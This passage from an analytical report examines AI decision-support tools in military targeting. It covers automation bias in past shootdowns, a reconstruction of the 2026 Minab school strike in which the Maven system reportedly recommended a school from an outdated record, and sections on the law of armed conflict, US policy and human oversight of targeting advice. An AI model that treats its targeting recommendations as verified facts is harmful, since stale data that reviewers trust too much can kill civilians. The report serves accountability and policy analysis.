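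If the 20-second figure is right, the army had time for a longer review. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty analysts working 12 hours a day could finish in under 11 days. An officer would have less time if a marked man were about to leave a building, but the army could have examined most of the evidence against the man before it started tracking him.

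Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely establish what part such a system played in a particular attack. If the army kept digital records of each review, they could settle some of the dispute over Lavender.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People have died both because operators accepted a machine's wrong output and because they disregarded its correct output. Telling crews to trust their screens less would have made sense after the Patriot shootdowns, but the same advice could have made things worse on the Vincennes, where people misreported the altitude that the screen showed correctly.

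The officer advising Rogers needed only to look at his own console, but the Patriot crew needed a separate source of information.

A system can also be right about one thing and wrong about another in the same incident. The Vincennes crew disregarded a correct altitude and accepted a military code that came from a different aircraft.

These cases don't show how often operators make either mistake. Investigators examine disasters and occasionally near misses, but they have much less reason to study a correct warning that an operator accepted. In the war in which Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, its crews also accepted nine correct warnings of ballistic missiles. If the crews had been suspicious enough to reject every missile warning, the two aircraft would have survived, but the nine missiles would have continued towards the areas the crews were protecting.

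## The Minab school strike of February 2026

American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. It was a school day, and teachers who had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran were calling parents to collect their children. As of July, this was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

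Satellite images, videos and lists of names make it fairly clear what happened on the ground, but what happened inside the US military is much less certain. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and nearly every detail about the target database, the warnings and the Maven Smart System comes from anonymous sources.

The casualty figures have converged over time. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same two totals, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). On the day of the strike, Iranian officials reported 51 students killed, and they raised the figure to 149 the next day. By 11 March they were reporting at least 175 people dead, while state media had settled on 168. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the figure to 156,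 including an unborn child, but Iran's football team still wore "#168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup.

### A school on a former naval base

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school was less than 100 yards from the remaining base, and by 2026 it had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

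People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the school a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

The missiles therefore seem to have hit where people aimed them. The UN mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact" and ruled out an errant missile or spillover from the attack next door, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). A preliminary US assessment, reported in CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*, suggested that American forces did not intentionally target the school. Both findings can be true if the people who chose the building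 did not know it was a school.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) could have corrected the record years earlier, without anyone having to overrule a recommendation, if someone had compared it with a newer image. When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

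### The note in another tool

At least one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. An unnamed US official similarly told the Associated Press that the discovery did not spread widely enough among the agencies and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

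A reviewer who read the note in 2026 would have had good grounds to reject the target. But to find the note, she would have needed to know that the other tool existed and to have a reason to search it for this building. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, which dates from the 1980s and whose replacement is years behind schedule.

The Decoder also reports that the target imagery was seven years old. If so, even that imagery should have shown the fence and the separate entrances, which were in place by 2016. Its age alone would not explain the mistake, because someone looking at it could have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base.

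### The warnings

In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes that included the one on the school. If the reports are right, this is the most damaging step for the commanders. Two of Cohen's unnamed sources said they acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the platform that staff use to develop targets and called for staff to verify the old information again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).

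A commander could act on such a warning without knowing about the school, by holding the target back until somebody had looked at a recent image. But an alert about a record's age does not distinguish a school from a bunker that has stood unchanged for 20 years. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, commanders may have come to see it as routine, but neither article gives the number of entries that carried it.

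Checking them all would have been a lot of work, but probably feasible. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day. If fifty analysts split 1,000 targets and spent an hour on each, they would each work 20 hours, less than two twelve-hour shifts. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military's regional and other major commands. Staff could also have postponed strikes on the targets with the oldest records until later in the campaign.

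Rejecting the school as a target would have given up little military advantage, because a commander could still have attacked the neighbouring Guard compound. Amnesty International UK found that guided weapons hit 12 other structures there.

### What Maven added

In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of AI's part in the strike, based on people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

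"Recommended" could mean that Maven picked the building out of the database and ranked it highly, or that it carried over an entry from a list people had drawn up years before. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign, which fits either version. In both, the recommendation depended on the old record, so a staff officer who took Maven's output as confirmation that the building was military would have been counting the same evidence twice.

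That officer could have rejected the site, but she would not have seen why she should unless she knew that Maven had not checked the record against a recent picture. Maven's map outlines protected places in blue, but this would presumably not have helped, because the record did not list the building as a school.

Less is known about Claude's role. Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, according to The New York Times. Amnesty International USA reports that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

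### The last human checks

According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the base would have been a deliberate target, which staff choose well in advance. It was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers review. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If something seemed wrong, they would ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images.

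The image comparison could have revealed the fence and the new entrances, but someone would have had to become suspicious first. Albergotti writes that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The lawyers would have had the same difficulty, because a lawyer who reads "naval facility" in the record does not know there is a school to object to. A web search could have helped any of them. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison.

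As another check, a commander can ask the national intelligence agencies to vet a target. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder's summary does not make clear whether the command started the vetting process.

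The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Cohen's and Albergotti's sources mention no such commander. Intelligence about a person's location would have been recent, giving the people approving the strike a new reason to look at the building. They might also have had less time to do so, because the commander could leave.

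The mission said that US forces had been aware of "a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. But the United States did not cooperate with the mission or answer its requests in June for information and meetings, so the mission's conclusion about what US officers knew is less secure than its finding that the missiles were aimed at the school.

### The missing civilian-harm review

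Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. They could have raised the alarm without doubting the software or the original analyst, because they start by asking who might be in or near a building.

Wes Bryant worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon set up on Congress's instructions. He told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. People already knew the lists were out of date when Bryant worked there. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the strike a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

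The cuts can't explain the whole failure. Congress called for the office in late 2022, three years after the analyst's note, so the bad record had already gone uncorrected for years before there was an office to cut. A fully staffed team might still have missed one building among more than 1,000 targets. But the school had a website and a painted playground, so a team looking for civilians would have had a much better chance of finding it than a reviewer reading a target record.

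### Three explanations

Within three weeks of the strike, some people had argued that AI chose the school and others that it had nothing to do with the mistake. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a part, citing the investigation. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other software, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti went further in Semafor and blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs.

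| Account | What went wrong | AI's part | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, for Semafor, March | Analysts missed changes at the site, or failed to put them in the database | Did not cause the error and might have prevented it | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Cohen, for CNN, July | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence to save time | Not discussed | Unnamed sources |
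| Bloomberg, September, as summarised by EconoTimes | The old record entered Maven, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | Unnamed people involved in the internal review |

The accounts agree that the error began with old information that people had failed to update. Semafor's sources can be right about this even if Maven later recommended the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes Bloomberg's findings as a faulty record passing through a hurried process that relied heavily on AI, which is consistent with both outdated information and a recommendation by Maven.

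The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the reviewers knew. Albergotti suggests that they had little reason for doubt, but Cohen reports explicit warnings. Albergotti and Cohen may be describing different people. An analyst checking a target folder might never have seen an alert that a senior commander had already dismissed for the whole list. Albergotti's description of the final review also comes largely from people who know how the military usually chooses targets, so it is weaker evidence about this strike.

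CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts point to different mistakes. Someone who bypasses a warning to save time knowingly accepts the risk that the information is wrong, while someone who trusts Maven too much believes the information is right. Both mistakes could have happened at the same headquarters. Trust in Maven could also have led commanders to ignore the alerts, if they assumed that it had drawn on newer information, but nobody has reported that they reasoned this way.

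The AI system that the military was using reportedly recommended the school as a target, which complicates the claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Albergotti is probably right that software could have compared the satellite images or found the school online. But AI's capabilities in February 2026 mattered less than which data the military had connected to the system and what people had asked it to check.

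### The reply that a human decided

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said at a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry, but it is very likely correct. It is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting, which described Maven as informing a human decision and did not say that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. Anthropic's chief executive also said that a human makes the final targeting decisions.

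The reply rebuts the claim that Maven attacked the school on its own, and it keeps responsibility with the people who approved the target. Human Rights Watch (2026) relied on that responsibility when it said that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". But a person's approval of the strike does not show whether that person saw the warnings, opened an image, or knew where Maven's recommendation came from.

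### Data, staffing, command or AI

The first failure was an incorrect record of the school. With a correct one, the school would probably have been on the no-strike list, and nobody would have needed to remove it from a target list in the last two days.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders then made the more serious failure. Old records are common in intelligence, which is presumably why the platform had alerts. The commanders had the authority to hold the target back and a specific reason to do so. The United States had also helped to choose the day the war began, so it had created much of the time pressure itself. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Commanders also need qualified people to do the checking, and Shanahan said that targeting had withered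 as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

AI's role is the least certain. Taking Maven out of the process might not have saved the school, because the old record could have reached the strike list without it. In 1999 the CIA, without AI, used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

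Maven could still have made the same kind of mistake more likely. It let a small staff assemble a long target list quickly, and some staff reportedly took its recommendations as a sign that the targets were valid. Staff could have spent the hours it saved checking old records, but according to CNN, commanders were in too much of a hurry.

### The unpublished inquiry

Cohen's sources said that within a week, US military analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the normal third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. The official said the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's other sources said they could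 have.

The general's report reached Central Command in April. The official said the later delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Democratic senators asked in July for the findings within a week. President Trump said that month he didn't think there could be a conclusive report, though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to explain what had happened.

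In October, people familiar with the matter said senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026). Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth to give a publication date by 26 October. By early December, there was still no news of the report's release.

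The report could settle much of the dispute over AI if it includes the digital records of how the target was approved. The most useful records would show who dismissed the alerts, whether the person who approved the strike could see the alerts in Maven, and whether anyone opened a satellite image taken after 2016.

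## What law and policy require of the person who approves

The digital records from Minab would also matter in law, because the law of armed conflict judges people by what they did with the information they had. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation has the same legal duties as one who approves a staff officer's. Most government policy on machines in targeting, however, concerns weapons that fire without approval.

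### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states these duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts its basic rules on attacks as binding.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A naval building that has become a school no longer qualifies, even if its database entry has not changed. A high recognition score does not prove that a building qualifies either. When there is doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a house or a school, Additional Protocol I presumes that it is civilian, but a reviewer who sees no reason for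 doubt will not apply that presumption. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023.

Article 57 of the protocol sets out precautions for "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it binds the staff as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

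States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's officer with a missile ten seconds away can verify very little, while a staff that has known about a warehouse for a month can get a new photograph. Better software may increase what the law requires, because a headquarters that can compare old and new images in seconds would struggle to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible. It is less clear how far commanders can rely on a lack of time when their own side caused it.

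When attackers can choose between several targets that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires them to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose the software ranks the warehouse fourth and an isolated fuel depot fortieth, and destroying either would stop the missile unit. A commander who sees only the top ten cannot make the comparison the rule requires.

The rule of proportionality requires the commander to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. To do this, the commander has to compare lives and homes with a military gain, and there is no common unit for the two.

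### What a reasonable commander would do with the advice

Lawyers test such judgments against those of a "reasonable commander". *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. In the 2003 Galić judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, a UN tribunal used a similar test, based on a well-informed person making "reasonable use of the information available".

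A commander could therefore act lawfully on advice that turns out to be wrong. If the force had tested the system in similar terrain, other sources agreed with it and nothing on the screen suggested a problem, approval might well be reasonable. Approving the same target after dismissing an alert that the record was out of date would be much harder to defend. The commander would need a reason to believe the old information was still accurate, and time pressure at the start of a campaign is a weak reason when the commander's own side set the schedule.

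A competent commander would also want to know when the system tends to fail. Someone who used a model trained on deserts to find targets in a jungle, without asking how it performed there, could be acting unreasonably even if they read each recommendation carefully. But the standard depends partly on what other competent commanders do. If an armed force trains all its officers to accept the software's output, a court may have trouble finding a more careful commander to compare them with. Courts have not yet settled how the standard applies to AI advice.

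The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, takes a firmer position. It says humans must make the legal determinations, in observations published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. They may use software to inform themselves, but relying solely on one system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". The ICRC bases this on the duty to assess information from all available sources. Two programs that read the same old database entry would presumably not count as two sources.

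The ICRC also wants users to have time to deliberate and to be able to check a system's output against other information, challenge it, and disregard it. It is most cautious about tools that recommend actions or make predictions. When one program combines identification, damage estimates and planning, people who used to contribute at each step may be left to decide only whether to trust it. The ICRC's views are influential, but they do not bind states as a treaty does.

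### Whether software turns proportionality into a calculation

Dorsey argues that decision support can reduce proportionality to arithmetic, which she sees as part of an older trend. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. The United States and some allies have used it.

Suppose the cutoff is five civilian deaths, and a headquarters is considering two strikes that are each expected to kill four. One would destroy a launcher that is about to fire on a city, and the other would destroy a truck full of spare uniforms. A local commander has the authority to approve both, but the second would almost certainly be unlawful. The cutoff only determines who decides, and Dorsey worries that officers come to use it to judge whether a strike is lawful. Software that quickly produces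 casualty estimates for hundreds of targets could strengthen this habit.

She also warns of anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgments towards it. If the software estimates three deaths and a new report suggests that a family has moved in, the commander may raise the estimate only to five, when starting afresh would have led them to ten. Commanders who repeatedly follow the software may also lose the skill to make the judgment themselves.

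Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that people wrongly regard decision-support systems as benign because a human makes the final decision. Drawing on reports of Israel's practice in Gaza, they find that software now identifies, selects and nominates targets, which could limit or even exclude human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

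The counterargument is that software can help commanders meet their duties. The ICRC acknowledges that faster and wider analysis could make it easier to comply with the law, if people design and use the tools properly. Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians. A program that counts people entering a building may detect a family that a tired analyst missed. Some parts of a proportionality judgment, such as estimating the reach of a blast, are calculations anyway.

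Dorsey's case is strongest on the proportionality comparison itself, because no amount of data about the blast can establish how many deaths a launcher is worth. Machine-learning systems work with probabilities, and a language model can discuss an enemy's intentions in prose, so her description of decision-support systems as deterministic and unable to deal with ambiguity is less convincing. However, a commander might adopt a model's well-written proportionality argument without weighing the harm personally. Neither side offers measurements of whether commanders judge proportionality better or worse with software.

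Facts and values are also hard to separate in practice. If a targeting program contains values like those in the runway example, the ranking already includes part of the judgment about military advantage when the lawyer first sees it.

### Legal reviews before a system enters service

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Blanchard and Bruun found it unclear how far the requirement applies to advisory software. A program that changes how a force selects its targets is arguably part of a new method of warfare. But if the requirement covered every program that influences an attack, it might also cover weather forecasts and digital maps.

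A legal review would at least make someone ask in advance whether users could detect the system's errors, but its findings could soon be out of date. Companies have retrained algorithms for Maven overnight, and a lawyer who had reviewed the earlier version would know little about how the new one performs.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon last published a full update in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapons must also stay within the time and area the commander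 intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets and suggest them to the operator. The design and testing rules therefore apply to a missile system that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval, although such systems are generally exempt from the senior review.

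Software such as Maven is a harder case because it sends a recommendation to people who may then assign a separate aircraft. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence" (Breaking Defense, 2023). CSIS observes that in practice people read the directive's definition as covering drones and munitions. The directive therefore gives little guidance on how long a commander should examine Maven's advice or what else to consult. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also lacked a clear definition.

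The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He feared that 90 days was too short to analyse the risks.

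The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest available to outsiders.

NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, discuss the provision as a choice to rely on the chain of command over outside regulators. NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it does not explain what a person must check before approving a target.

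### International declarations and talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers advisory systems, since its description of military AI explicitly includes decision support. Under the declaration, states should train personnel to understand a system's limits, so that they can make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. The declaration has no inspectors and is not legally binding, so a commander who ignores it does not violate a treaty.

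The UN talks in Geneva could produce stronger rules, but for a narrower set of systems. Held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since they began in 2013, as Dorsey notes. A working definition from November 2024 covers systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A system that needs a person's approval for each attack, even one that takes three seconds to give, falls outside that definition.

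On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Unless negotiators widen the definition of an autonomous weapon, even a binding text would not cover most advisory systems. It could also give armed forces a reason to keep a nominal approval step in systems that would otherwise count as autonomous.

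A separate UN process covers AI in the military domain more broadly. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject and asked the secretary-general to gather views. Dorsey, Bo and two colleagues made a submission. So far the process has collected opinions but has not created duties for anyone who approves an attack.

### Who answers when approved advice is wrong

Under the law of war, people and states remain responsible for an attack, and the ICRC emphasises that no one, including a commander, can transfer that responsibility to a computer program. But an unlawful attack isn't always a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though certain courts have accepted recklessness for some offences. An officer who honestly but carelessly believed a false recommendation may have broken the duty to verify without being guilty of a war crime.

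Command responsibility doesn't fully close this gap. It makes superiors criminally liable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were committing war crimes, and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. A commander who learned that reviewers were knowingly approving civilians as targets could be liable. If the reviewers made only honest mistakes, there may be no crime for which their superior is responsible. The software can't be the offending subordinate, because it can't commit a crime. Commanders can still be liable for attacks they ordered themselves, and military law can punish carelessness as a failure of duty. The state also remains responsible for what its forces do, and may owe compensation, even if no court convicts anyone.

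In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had coordinates for a building that the Taliban had seized, but the aircraft's targeting system directed them to an empty field. They looked for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list but did not connect that entry with the coordinates the crew sent before firing. US Central Command concluded in 2016 that American forces had broken the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. It took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

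In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when a system fails, the nearest operator acts as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and protecting the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light suggested that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although they had acted on misleading information.

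A reviewer who has twenty seconds and a confidence score to judge an AI recommendation still puts her name on the approval, while the people who chose the data, bought the system and set the pace may be hard to identify. Investigators who stop at the last human decision can record that a responsible person was in control without correcting the cause of the error.

Elish's pattern doesn't always hold in military cases, however. The inquiry into the Vincennes recommended no discipline, and Hawley traced the Patriot crews' mistakes to designers, trainers and commanders. In 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone over the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. Victims' families may reasonably worry more that nobody will be held responsible for an attack than that a junior officer will take too much of the blame. Both outcomes are possible when many people contribute to a decision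 and the records stay secret.

### Congress

American law currently adds few requirements. The advocacy group ARI (2026) told the armed services committees in June that federal law does not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from attacking people "without real human control". In practice, the main rule is the Pentagon's directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring that AI gives an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). On 10 June the committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's language on human judgment into law. Its text largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Covered systems would have to let operators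 supervise and stop them, provide enough data for monitoring, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses.

The requirement to keep records would help most with a disputed approval, because investigators could see why the software proposed the target. How much it would help with purely advisory software depends on how the final text defines a covered system. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and that the testing office that checks them faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The provisions would become law only if both houses passed them and the president signed the bill.

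Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate bills on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam worked together on another, and the committee used substantial parts of it. A Senate bill of 8 June is called the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), explicitly named decision-support systems and raised the possible "erosion of meaningful human control". Oliverio reported that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment,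 the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or the companies that supply it, so the hearing produced more criticism than new evidence about how officers review targets. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to put directly to defence officials.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

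Suppliers can also set limits by contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons conflicted with that policy, and the conflict led to the company's break with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the company accepted the military's right to make military decisions, but that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

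The two sides were therefore closer on the use of autonomous weapons than on who should set the limit. The government's position has a practical basis, since a supplier that can withdraw or alter a model might do so during an operation. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system without government approval if forces depend on it. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year.

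But "any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law, and federal law does not clearly ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection of Anthropic's terms a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. That may be too strong, since the law of war and the directive still applied. A contract term is a poor substitute for public law, because a company can drop it and a competitor can offer the military a model without it.

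Anthropic's terms did not bar Claude from helping staff sort or rank targets for a person to approve, which is reportedly how the military used it in Iran. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision.

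## Changes to design and procedure that could make review effective

The law leaves each armed force to decide how its reviewers work, so a headquarters or its software supplier could make most of the proposed improvements without waiting for a treaty. Much of the evidence for these improvements comes from civilian experiments, in which a wrong answer harms nobody. Armed forces publish very little about how their own reviewers perform.

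### Judging before seeing the advice

A system could show the reviewer the original image and make her record a judgment, such as "military", "civilian" or "can't tell", before it shows the software's label. She could still change her mind, but she would have her own judgment to compare with the label. This should reduce anchoring and automation bias.

Some evidence suggests that it matters whether people see an AI summary before or after the evidence it summarizes. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw consumer reviews and an AI summary of them. They agreed with the summary more when it came first, and when it came after the reviews, it often did not change their opinions. Shopping is very different from targeting, but a commander who reads a one-line summary before any of the evidence is in a similar position to the participants who saw the summary first.

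A first judgment can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which 27 participants disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after controlling for whether the AI was right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Judging first may therefore help a reviewer reject a bad target but make them less likely to accept a correct warning that families are inside.

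In targeting, the reviewer also knows that the software flagged the image, because she is only shown flagged images. A headquarters could hide this by mixing in images of buildings that the software did not flag, but that adds work. Even without the extra images, spending five more minutes on each of 1,000 proposals takes about 83 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for each of seven people. The method probably makes most sense for buildings in towns.

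### The age, source and certainty of the data

A target's entry could show when someone last confirmed it, who wrote it, and whether the other evidence comes from the same record. At Minab, the label "naval facility" would have appeared with the date of the last image checked against it. A reviewer can read a date in seconds, but someone must first add reliable dates to databases that lack them.

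The screen can also show the software's confidence in its advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make high-stakes decisions with AI. When participants could see the AI's confidence, they relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

High confidence in a label doesn't show what a building is used for. How a system words its confidence also matters. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second because it shows the user what the number is based on. A targeting system could similarly report how often its label was correct in tests on similar buildings, which would also reveal when nobody had run such tests.

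### Hard stops for old data

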